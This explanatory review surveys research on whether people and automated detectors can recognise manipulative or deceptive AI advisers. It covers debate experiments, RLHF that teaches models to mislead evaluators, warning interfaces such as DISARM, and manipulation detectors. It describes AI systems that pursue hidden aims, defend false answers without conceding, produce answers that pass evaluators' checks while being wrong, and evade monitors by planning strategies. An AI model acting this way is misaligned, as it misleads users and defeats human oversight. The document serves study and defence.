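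The studies by Sabour and colleagues and by Shen and colleagues relied mainly on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, and much more capable models have appeared since. Shen and colleagues repeated their experiment on 115 people using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and found an average belief change of 15.8 points, almost the same as with GPT-4o. But that average ignores the direction of the change and includes participants who had a neutral assistant, so two models could have the same average and still differ in how well they manipulate people.

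A stronger model might argue more convincingly for a harmful option, with fewer signs of pressure, or it might refuse to argue for it. When Wu and colleagues encouraged 23 models to favour sponsored flights, the share of expensive recommendations varied widely even though the models were all fairly recent, so capability alone does not predict how a model will treat its users. Researchers who repeat these experiments with newer models will have to check how often the assistant pursued its hidden aim, because users cannot be expected to detect an aim that it did not pursue.

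## Can people tell a misleading expert from an honest one?

In a typical experiment on detecting lies, participants judge whether someone they see or hear is lying or telling the truth. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents covering 24,483 judges, who had no special training or equipment. On average, the judges were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

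Judges correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. Since they mistook the other 39% of truths for lies, a judge calling a statement a lie raises the odds that it is one by a factor of only about 1.2.

People might be bad at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because lies produce few signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) tested both explanations and found that people strongly associate deception with an impression of incompetence (*r* = 0.59). If so, experts who sound competent and chatbots that write fluently will tend to escape suspicion.

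One objection to these experiments is that laboratory lies carry low stakes. A student who lies for a study has little to fear from being caught, so she may give less away than a fraudster who faces prison. But an honest person suspected of fraud also has reason to be nervous, so higher stakes could make everyone look more suspicious without making liars easier to pick out.

### The presumption of honesty

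People recognise truths more often than lies because they tend to believe what they hear. Levine (2014) explains this with truth-default theory, which holds that people passively presume others are honest and consider whether a statement is true only when something triggers suspicion, such as a contradiction or an obvious motive to lie. In *Automated Trust*, Levine (2026) applies the theory to AI and argues that this default makes people vulnerable to misinformation.

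The question in a lie-detection experiment is itself a trigger, so people may notice even fewer lies when nobody has prompted them.

Since people are better at recognising truths than lies, their accuracy depends on how many of each they meet. A model by Hee Sun Park and Levine expresses this as a weighted average:

accuracy = (share of truths × accuracy on truths) + (share of lies × accuracy on lies)

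| Share of honest statements | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 47% | 54% |
| 90% | 0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 0.1 × 61% + 0.9 × 47% | 48.4% |

*A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) examines the consequences of using equal numbers of truths and lies, as almost all experiments do. Outside the laboratory, most statements are probably honest, so people should be right more often, but they would still recognise only 47% of lies. When 90% of statements are honest, only about 12% of their accusations are correct. Someone who believed everything would be right 90% of the time, which is a good argument for presuming honesty as long as an occasional lie does little harm.

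The calculation assumes that people are equally trusting in every setting. Levine and Street's *Lie–truth judgments* compares truth-default theory with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, which treats people as Bayesian reasoners who use whatever information is available. On that account, people who know they are among liars should believe less of what they hear. If they believed 20 percentage points fewer of both the truths and the lies, they would recognise 41% of truths and 67% of lies. With 10% of statements honest, their accuracy would rise from 48.4% to 64.4%, although they would be no better at reading behaviour.

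Both theories concern what people conclude while they listen. In everyday life, people can also compare a story with receipts, messages and other people's accounts, and Levine calls fact-checking the gold standard for finding out whether information is accurate. The 54% figure is people's accuracy when they judge a speaker without such evidence, so it doesn't measure how often lies go undetected in everyday life.

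### One adviser or two

Checking a claim is hardest when the speaker knows much more than the listener. Researchers who study how people could supervise advanced AI have recreated this situation in "consultancy" experiments. An expert argues for either the right or the wrong answer to a question, and a judge who can't look up the answer decides whether to accept the expert's. In "debate" experiments, a second expert argues for the other answer.

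*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard two-choice questions about long science-fiction stories. Only the experts had read the stories, but they could show judges short extracts, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Nineteen people, including 12 students from New York University's debating team, took turns as experts and judges. In other sessions, GPT-4 played the expert.

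Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with GPT-4 Turbo in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their program generated 16 versions of each argument and used the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. The table shows how often human judges chose the right answer.

| Experts | One expert | Two opposed experts |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 74% | 84% |
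| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 78% | 88% |

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so even a single expert of unknown honesty helped on average.

That average combines very different results for honest and misleading experts. In the sessions with human experts, judges rejected misleading advice 60% of the time. If experts argued for each answer equally often, the average implies that judges rejected honest advice only about 12% of the time. This is much better than people do in ordinary lie detection. Judges could ask questions, demand quotations and continue until they were satisfied, so they had far more to go on than a speaker's manner.

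A second expert mainly helps by supplying what the first one leaves out. Michael and colleagues examined judges' mistakes in sessions with human experts. In 52% of the mistakes with a single expert, the judge had failed to extract key evidence that the expert was hiding. This problem did not arise in debates, because the other expert had read the same story and wanted to expose the omission. A claim also becomes more credible when an informed opponent could have refuted it but didn't. This may be why judges needed an average of 2.7 rounds to decide a debate, compared with 4 when they questioned one expert.

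As in the *RogueAI* test, the judges in debates knew that exactly one of the two debaters was misleading them, so they only had to compare the arguments.

These advantages depend on the second expert wanting the first to fail. A traveller would learn more from a rival airline's assistant than from a second website that earns the same commission. Judges still made mistakes in debates, and in 46% of those mistakes the honest expert had not made good use of the available evidence.

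GPT-4 was a worse liar than the human experts. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued alone for the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that clumsy lies gave GPT-4 away, while judges who caught no lie could not be sure it was honest. This also helps explain why adding a second expert did not help. The result is now of historical interest because it describes a 2023 model that the researchers had not pushed very hard to deceive.

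When Khan and colleagues made a single expert more persuasive, language models acting as judges became less accurate, but when they made both experts in a debate more persuasive, the judges became more accurate. The researchers did not show the same trends in people.

A later study, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), had people with mainstream or sceptical views of COVID-19 judge real claims about the disease. It compared 448 debates with 448 consultancies, in which the judge talked to a single adviser. Judges were again more accurate after debates. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence rose by 20.0% after a consultancy and by 9.9% after a debate.

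### Training that rewards approval

In all these experiments, the researchers told the expert which answer to defend. A model might also learn to mislead people without such an instruction. Developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model to score well. If raters can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one, this process rewards convincing answers.

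In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models in this way and had people assess their answers from before and after the training. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to check each answer about a long text. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know which version of a model they were assessing.

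| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Texts, trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Texts, trained on general chatbot ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made them better at defending their errors. On the text questions, they invented more believable evidence and contradicted themselves less. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and passed the simple tests that evaluators tended to write. Evaluators did not reduce their effort, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

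When training the model to write programs, Wen and colleagues rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a substitute for human ratings. The model's goal, in the functional sense, was to pass whatever checks the evaluator was likely to make. This goal is opposed to the evaluator's only when an incorrect program would pass her checks, and she is least able to recognise those cases.

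A later article, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes whether ordinary training would produce this result. It reports that the original code cut off the stories so early that about 86–88% of the training examples lacked the information needed to answer, and that the model that predicted the ratings did not see the stories at all. The trained model had no way to learn the right answers, so it could improve its score only by sounding convincing. After the critics repaired one of the three setups, in part by supplying the full stories and switching to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

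A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many companies also shorten texts to save computing power, and that real evaluators don't have time to read long documents either. Shortening texts is reasonable for that purpose, but training a model on questions it usually can't answer is an odd way to represent normal practice, so the critics have the stronger argument. The experiment is still good evidence that people can become worse at rejecting wrong answers after a model is trained for approval, but it is weak evidence of how often standard training has that effect. The critics did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, and they would be somewhat surprised if the shortened texts explained most of the effect on programs.

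### Learning from an adviser's record

People usually consult the same chatbot many times, so they have a chance to learn whether they can trust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether they do, using more recent models (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser.

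In the clearest of the four experiments, an adviser based on GPT-4.5 argued either for the right answer to all of the first four questions or for the wrong answer to all four. The fifth question was always one that the participant had already answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The adviser argued for the wrong answer to it, and the table shows how often the participant's mind was changed.

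| | Adviser had always been right | Adviser had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Participants received no feedback | 38% | 48% |

People quickly learned to distrust a bad adviser when they got feedback, but without it they followed the bad adviser about as often as the good one. The 95% interval for the 10-point difference in the bottom row runs from roughly 30 points in favour of the bad adviser to 10 points in favour of the good one. The difference could easily be due to chance, and any real caution towards the bad adviser was probably modest.

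Feedback can also help an opponent that waits for the right moment. Among people who had seen confirmation that the adviser was right four times, 67% let it talk them out of a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had not.

What people already knew gave them some protection against false advice, but mainly on questions they could have answered themselves, where they least needed advice. Jones and colleagues pooled the trials in which the truth of the adviser's position was independent of the adviser's record. When participants were 90% confident in their original answer, advisers were about 17 percentage points more successful at arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. When participants were 50% confident, the difference was only about one point.

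The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers. On the final question, participants accepted 78% of GPT-5's true positions and 63% of its false ones, compared with 65% and 33% for human advisers. The gap between true and false was 15 points for GPT-5 and 32 for human advisers, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants were clearly more willing to agree with GPT-5 overall, even though 94% of them correctly identified it as an AI.

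Newer models also seem less likely to reveal that the answer they are defending is false. When defending a false answer, GPT-4.5 sometimes admitted that the participant was right, but GPT-5 never did in 702 conversations. The researchers had removed some of the hardest answers to defend before testing GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6% of its false arguments even on the questions that remained.

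### Mistaken or misleading?

Like the maintainer who refused the harmful code, a judge can reject a wrong answer without recognising that the adviser's goal is opposed to hers. In the consultancy experiments, the researchers scored only the judge's final answer, so the results don't show what the judge thought the adviser was trying to do.

After their first experiment, in which everyone received feedback, Jones and colleagues asked participants to rate how likely it was that any incorrect statements were honest errors, and how likely it was that someone had instructed the adviser to mislead them. On a seven-point scale, the adviser that was always wrong scored 5.7 for error and 5.9 for deception. The adviser did have instructions to mislead, so the researchers conclude that people are poor at telling ignorance from malice.

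The participants' uncertainty may have been reasonable, though. An adviser that guesses between two answers will be wrong four times in a row one time in 16, while one that always misleads will be wrong every time. Four wrong answers multiply the odds of deception relative to guessing by 16. Someone who initially thought deception was 5% likely should then think it about 46% likely, which is close to even. A longer series of answers would have better distinguished deception from guessing.

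Without feedback, participants' ratings of the advisers did not seem to match their choices. In the second experiment, they rated the bad adviser as incorrect more often than the good one (4.0 against 3.0 out of 7), but on the final question both advisers persuaded them about 90% of the time. Participants may have noticed that the bad adviser was unreliable without acting on it. However, they were very unsure about the final question, with an average confidence of 23%, so they may have doubted the adviser and still trusted it more than their own guess.

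To test whether people can recognise an intention to mislead, researchers need to compare a deceptive adviser with one that makes the same errors in good faith. The fourth experiment came close, because the human advisers answered the questions themselves before the researchers assigned some of them to defend an answer they had chosen and others an answer they had rejected. The table shows how often the advisers persuaded the participant on the final question.

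| Position | Adviser had chosen this answer | Adviser had rejected this answer |
|---|---|---|
| True | 56% | 74% |
| False | 43% | 26% |

If participants could sense insincerity, advisers should have been less persuasive whenever they defended an answer they had rejected. This happened only with false answers, where advisers who believed the answer misled people more often than those who had rejected it. Advisers defending a true answer they had rejected were the most persuasive of all, perhaps because they had changed their minds and could explain why. Overall, advisers succeeded about as often with answers they had rejected (48%) as with answers they had chosen (50%). This suggests that people responded to the quality of the argument rather than to the adviser's sincerity, but the pattern is tentative because each figure in the table is based on about 30 conversations.

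## Does pointing out manipulation help people resist it?

People who can't tell a misleading adviser from an honest one might do better if someone else pointed out the manipulation. A warning could name the tactic in a chatbot's reply, or the interest behind it, while the user can still ignore the advice. It helps only if users notice it, believe it and act differently because of it. Even users who believe a warning may not act on it. For example, a shopper who knows that a website added a countdown timer to rush her may still hurry in case the offer really does end.

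### Spotting deceptive designs

The countdown timer is a dark pattern, a design that steers people towards choices that benefit a website or app and that they might not otherwise make. Other examples are boxes that come already ticked and buttons that make users feel foolish for declining. These designs are easier to study than conversations because everyone sees the same thing.

Di Geronimo, Braz and colleagues (2020), in *UI Dark Patterns and Where to Find Them*, found at least one dark pattern in 95% of 240 popular apps. The researchers worked in pairs to classify the apps because even experts overlook dark patterns. They then showed 589 people 30-second recordings of apps in use, two with a dark pattern and one without, and asked whether they had spotted a malicious design. 55% did not spot the dark patterns and another 20% were unsure. People did better once they knew what the researchers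 were asking about.

In *I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it* (2021), Bongard-Blanchy, Rossi and colleagues told 406 people in the United Kingdom what to look for, then showed them ten still images, nine of them with dark patterns, for 10 to 40 seconds each. To get credit, participants had to describe both the element that might influence them and what the service wanted from it. Even so, 59% identified the dark patterns in at least five of the nine images. Participants then read an explanation of each design and rated how likely it was to influence them, from −2 to 2.

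| Design | Identified it | Average rating of its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel page with messages about high demand | 84% | 0.39 |
| Button that shames people who decline | 71% | −0.85 |
| Next episode that starts by itself | 49% | 0.72 |
| Confusing page for closing an account | 16% | 0.36 |
| One button that accepts terms and advertising cookies together | 14% | 0.36 |

Messages about high demand are easy to spot because they only work if the user sees them. A hidden option is harder to spot because the user has to know that it should be there. Chatbots can use both methods. A flight-booking assistant could call a fare "almost gone", which the traveller can notice, or it could never mention the budget airline, which leaves nothing in the conversation to notice.

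### Does awareness protect people?

Before seeing the images, participants also rated how much they believed online designs could influence them. This general awareness mostly did not predict how susceptible they later said they were to the nine designs, but participants who spotted more dark patterns rated themselves slightly less susceptible. Each additional pattern spotted was associated with a rating 0.58 points lower on a scale from −18 to 18, so someone who spotted all nine would score about five points lower than someone who spotted none.

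Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues conclude that awareness does not equip people to oppose manipulation. Their survey is weak evidence for this because it asked people to predict their behaviour instead of observing it. The awareness question also asked whether designs can influence the participant. Anyone who agreed was already predicting that they would be influenced, so there is little reason to expect them to show greater resistance.

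*All in one stroke?* (2021), which draws on the same survey, argues that designs people recognise but find hard to resist need a different remedy from designs they overlook. Autoplay, which starts the next episode by itself, seems to belong to the first group. About half of the participants recognised it, and they rated it the most influential of the nine designs. They also tended to find it acceptable, perhaps because people who let the next episode play often want to watch it.

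In a study described by Di Geronimo and colleagues, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz pretended to offer participants a paid six-month data protection plan and measured how many accepted. When the page just asked people to accept or decline, 11% accepted. A mild dark pattern, which recommended accepting and put the refusal behind a button marked "Other options", raised this to 26%. An aggressive version, which made people who declined read about identity theft and wait ten seconds, raised it to 42%.

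Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues note that people in that study were more likely to notice the aggressive version than the mild one. The aggressive version also influenced more people, so a design can work without being hidden. Someone who recognises an obstacle may still give up because getting past it is tedious. The result doesn't show that noticing is useless, because the aggressive version pushed harder.

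### Warnings during a conversation

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, looked for the same separation in chatbot conversations. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media. At ten set points, the chatbot used a dark pattern and participants decided whether to go along with it. For example, it described one hotel warmly and at length, but gave only one plain sentence to another that was cheaper and better rated.

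A separate program read every reply, and a cartoon dog barked when the program detected a dark pattern. One group could dismiss the warning, and another had to write a response before continuing. Two more groups learned about dark patterns beforehand, and a fifth group received no help. Participants in every group could flag any message they thought contained a dark pattern.

People without help went along with the chatbot 71.7% of the time. Those who had dismissible warnings did so 53.7% of the time, and no other group differed significantly from the group without help. Yet 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message, and people with warnings did not report significantly greater awareness afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that recognising a dark pattern and resisting it may be separate outcomes.

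A simpler explanation for the missing flags is that people who have just watched a dog bark at a message have little reason to report it themselves, so their silence doesn't show that they failed to notice. The awareness ratings are better evidence, but with about 30 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

Going along with the chatbot was not always a mistake, either. At two of the ten points, it complimented the user and then made a suggestion. People accepted 77% of these suggestions and flagged only 4% of the compliments, but a suggestion can be sound even if it follows a compliment. To measure the flattery's effect, researchers would need to make the same suggestions without it.

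Requiring a written response did not clearly help or hurt. People in that group went along 63% of the time, which was not significantly different from the rate among people who got dismissible warnings or no help.

People can learn to recognise emotional manipulation without getting better at judging whether claims are true. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite five studies with 7,286 participants in which training helped people identify the technique, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only if they were also reminded to think about accuracy. This makes sense because an emotional appeal can accompany a true claim as easily as a false one.

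### When advisers disclose their own interests

A warning can also come from the adviser. Doctors and financial advisers often have to tell clients about a conflict of interest. Smith and colleagues point to two experiments in which disclosure had unwelcome effects, though one might expect it to make clients discount the advice accordingly.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar. An adviser who had seen the jar more closely suggested a value to each of them, and some advisers earned more when the estimate was high. When the researchers disclosed this incentive, the advisers inflated their suggestions further. The estimators did not discount the suggestions enough to compensate, so disclosure left them worse off. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected people to discount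 their advice, or because they felt that exaggerating was acceptable once people had been warned.

In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that disclosing a conflict of interest made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. A client who rejects advice just after hearing about a commission seems to accuse the adviser of dishonesty, and the disclosure can also sound like a request for a favour. The pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure, when people could decide in private, and when they could change their minds later. Recognition rose while resistance fell, which is stronger evidence that the two are separable than finding no effect on one of them would be.

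Disclosure does not always backfire. In *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013), Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found what the title states. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein found that advisers who would have to disclose a conflict of interest tended to avoid it when given the choice. A disclosure requirement can therefore change the adviser's behaviour before the client hears anything.

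Users may feel less pressure to spare a chatbot's feelings than a person's, especially if a separate program gives the warning. The exaggeration is more likely to carry over to chatbots. If a company trains a sales assistant on conversations with users who see warnings, training will favour whatever still sells, which might be stronger claims or tactics the warnings miss.

### The DISARM trial

Smith and colleagues tested DISARM, a separate interface that warns people while they talk to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. In a trial of an early version, 12 people read the short labels under the chatbot's replies but rarely used a detailed side panel. The final version interrupts the user once, after the chatbot's third reply, with a brief tutorial and a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative.

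From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. A user who opens the reply sees the relevant phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it may influence her, and the hidden aim it may serve. She can also open a summary of the whole conversation.

In the trial, 488 participants in the United States rated their agreement with eight statements from 0 to 100, chose a topic and exchanged seven to ten messages with the chatbot. The researchers had adapted the chatbot from Shen and colleagues' adviser. If someone asked about managing money, for example, the chatbot might push them towards risky decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 238 participants to see the disclosures and 250 to use the same chatbot without them.

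| | Without disclosures | With disclosures |
|---|---|---|
| Average belief before the conversation (0–100) | 37.5 | 35.5 |
| Belief shift towards the hidden aim | 15.3 points | 3.3 points |
| Rise in confidence | 11.2 points | 10.7 points |
| Trust in the chatbot's good intentions (out of 7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Advice seemed biased (out of 7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

The disclosures reduced the belief shift by about 12 points (95% interval: 8 to 16). This is good evidence that they protected people from the chatbot's influence, at least for one conversation.

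Smith and colleagues report a 78% reduction, but this figure is less certain than the 12-point difference between the groups. The system offered participants topics they had rated low, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer again. If this alone added three points in both groups, the chatbot moved people by 12.3 points without the disclosures and 0.3 with them, a 98% reduction. A third group with an impartial adviser would have shown how far beliefs move without manipulation.

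The trial also can't show which part of DISARM worked. Participants saw the notice, the tags and the explanations together, so a single blunt warning might have worked as well. Some may also have lowered their final rating to avoid looking gullible, since they had just read in the interface that the chatbot was pushing them the other way and they had nothing to lose by lowering it.

Other warnings have been less effective. "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce purchases of promoted e-books, and warnings about a biased writing assistant did not reduce its influence. DISARM's disclosures were more specific than either, naming an aim and pointing to the phrase that served it. A label that only identifies a message as AI-written gives readers neither piece of information. Specificity may explain the difference in results, but the experiments also differed in many other ways.

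People who saw disclosures did not necessarily become better at detecting manipulation, because the interface told them about it. Their lower trust shows that they believed the disclosures. Trust in the chatbot's intentions fell by 0.84 standard deviations, while the intention to act on its advice fell by only 0.52. We should expect a gap like this even if the loss of trust fully explains the change in intentions, so it does not by itself show another separation between recognition and response. For example, if the two ratings had a correlation of 0.62 within each group, a drop of 0.84 in trust would produce a drop of 0.52 in the intention to act.

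### How people answered the chatbot

The researchers also classified all 1,927 messages that participants with disclosures sent to the chatbot. A message could belong to more than one category.

| Type of message | Share of messages | Correlation with belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| No resistance | 40.5% | 0.28 |
| Argued with the content | 28.4% | −0.13 |
| Redirected the chatbot or refused a request | 24.0% | −0.13 |
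| Expressed disbelief, discomfort or anger | 7.0% | −0.22 |
| Challenged the chatbot's motives | 4.6% | −0.08 |

Two in five messages showed no resistance, but this probably overstates how often people went along with a chatbot after a warning, because the total includes messages sent before the first disclosure. Participants sent about eight messages each, and up to three of those came before it. The classification also covers only the group with disclosures, so it can't show whether the disclosures made people argue more.

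People can resist without saying so. This group's beliefs moved by only 3.3 points on average, although many of its messages were cooperative. A traveller who suspects a travel agent's motives may keep asking polite questions but believe less of what the agent says.

Participants who argued with the content more often moved slightly less towards the hidden aim, but this link accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief shift. Challenging the chatbot's motives did not predict the direction of the shift. The 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.25 to just below zero for arguing and from −0.21 to 0.04 for challenging motives. The true values could easily be the same, so these results do not show that arguing works better. People who challenged motives more often did change their ratings less overall, in whichever direction.

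None of these correlations shows that how people replied to the chatbot protected them, because someone who already disagrees with it will both argue more and change their mind less. Researchers could separate the effect of the replies from that of prior disagreement by randomly assigning some participants to demand evidence for every claim and others to ask about the chatbot's motives.

### Where the labels came from

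Before writing each reply, the chatbot made a plan that named any tactic and hidden aim it would use. DISARM took its labels from that plan, so it did not have to detect manipulation itself. A company that uses a manipulative assistant is unlikely to hand over such plans. The trial therefore shows what effect accurate labels can have, but it doesn't show how much a tool that sees only the conversation would help users.

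Smith and colleagues tried and failed to produce labels from the text alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model also labelled replies. They measured agreement with κ (kappa), which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa between the two people was 0.352 to 0.486, depending on what they were labelling, but only 0.010 to 0.106 between the language model and them.

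If two judges each called half of the replies manipulative, they would agree on 50% of replies by chance alone. A κ of 0.4 would mean that they agree on 70%, and a κ of 0.1 that they agree on 55%.

The disagreement between the two people may matter more than the model's failure, because it suggests that the text often doesn't show whether someone is being manipulative. "You deserve this" can be kindness or flattery, depending on the speaker's aim. A better model could not identify an aim that the words don't reveal, although it might find one in the pattern of a whole conversation.

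Overt tactics are easier to detect. In the experiment with the barking dog, two researchers agreed 90.7% of the time (κ = 0.78) on whether a reply contained a dark pattern. Both had helped design the experiment, and they were judging obvious cases, such as a chatbot that claimed to remember the smell of bread. Smith and colleagues, by contrast, had made their chatbot subtler after people in the early test saw through it without help.

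### Automatic detectors

In *Detecting Malicious AI Agents Through Simulated Interactions*, Pi, Bettison and Becker (2025) tested detectors on short conversations about eight kinds of decision, including financial and ethical ones. Language models played both the users and the assistants, and some assistants had instructions to lead the user to a bad decision. Another model then examined each conversation for manipulation.

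When the detector had to answer yes or no, it almost never flagged a benign assistant, but it missed 73% of the malicious ones. When the researchers instead had it rate manipulation from 0 to 10 and used a threshold of 2, it missed 20% of the malicious ones.

A lower threshold catches at least as many malicious assistants, but it can also flag more benign ones. The near-zero false alarm rate comes from the yes-or-no version, so we can't combine it with the 20%. The researchers chose 2 because it gave the best performance, and a threshold that works well on one set of conversations may do worse on another. A fair test would set the threshold in advance and apply it to new conversations.

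The malicious assistants were harder to detect when they first wrote a strategy. They received lower manipulation scores, and the simulated users rejected their advice less often. Pi and colleagues describe assistants that agreed with the user at first, then dwelt on the risks of the user's choice, and only later introduced an alternative. The compliance results may not apply to people, because a language model playing a user may not be persuaded by the same things.

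Srivastav and colleagues made detection easier in one respect, by using single replies with overt manipulation. Half of the replies in their collection contained one of ten kinds of hidden intention, such as promoting a product or inventing a consensus. The table shows how well four language models detected these intentions without being told which kind to look for. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that 5% of replies are manipulative.

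| Detector | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 52% | 3% | about 46% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 40% | 4% | about 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | about 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | about 7% |

No detector had both few misses and few false alarms. Some apparent false alarms may have been correct, because a reply could contain a kind of manipulation the researchers had not intended. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

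Most detectors were more accurate when they had a description of the particular kind of manipulation, but many of their flags could still be wrong if that kind was rare. With such a description, GPT-4.1 caught 99% of the replies that were needlessly cautious or preachy and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. Most of its flags would therefore be wrong if 5% or fewer of replies had this fault. Srivastav and colleagues write that only 2% of the flags would be correct at a 5% rate, but their own formula gives about 18%. The 2% figure, and the 5 correct and 243 false flags per 1,000 replies that they give with it, fit a rate of 0.5%.

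An interface that checks every reply also gives the detector many chances to be wrong about the same adviser. In a conversation with eight replies, a detector with a 3% false alarm rate has about a 22% chance of wrongly flagging at least one reply from an honest adviser, if its errors are independent. With a 19% rate, the chance is about 81%. A tool could wait for several suspicious replies before warning the user, but she might have taken the advice by then.

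### False alarms and general distrust

Every participant in the DISARM trial talked to a manipulative chatbot, so nobody saw honest advice falsely labeled as manipulative. A user can't tell a false label from a true one from the label alone, so she may discount honest advice as heavily as the participants discounted manipulative advice.

Suppose a detector warns 80% of users who have a manipulative adviser and 19% of those who have an honest one. If 50 of 1,000 users have a manipulative adviser, it will correctly warn 40 users and falsely warn about 180. If every warned user ignores the advice, the detector does more good than harm only when following manipulative advice is at least 4.5 times as harmful as ignoring honest advice. This may be the case for advice about pensions, but probably isn't for advice about hotel rooms.

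Failing to label a manipulative reply can also do harm, because users may assume an unlabeled reply is safe. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface that warns people about a chatbot may also reassure them that they can safely keep talking to it, a problem they call a "protective honeypot." Participants in their trial had to send at least seven messages, so the researchers could not see who would have left.

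Warnings might also make people distrust AI in general. In the DISARM trial, trust in AI assistants fell in both groups, but everyone had learned about the hidden aim before giving their final ratings. The only clear difference between the groups was that belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among participants who had seen the disclosures. One chatbot rigged by researchers is weak evidence about other chatbots, though people who trusted AI too much beforehand may have ended up with more accurate views.

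Research on misinformation is more reassuring. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 participants, in which teaching people about manipulation techniques made them better at judging what to believe without making them distrust everything. But most of this research had people judge fixed material such as social media posts, not an adviser who mixes good suggestions with bad ones.

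The barking dog experiment can be used to check this for chatbots, because participants also made choices when the chatbot used no dark pattern. If people with warnings accepted as many of those ordinary suggestions as people without them, the warnings made them more selective. If they accepted fewer, the warnings also led them to reject some good advice. A stronger test would randomly assign people an honest or a manipulative adviser, falsely label some of the honest advice as manipulative, and measure how much of it they still used.
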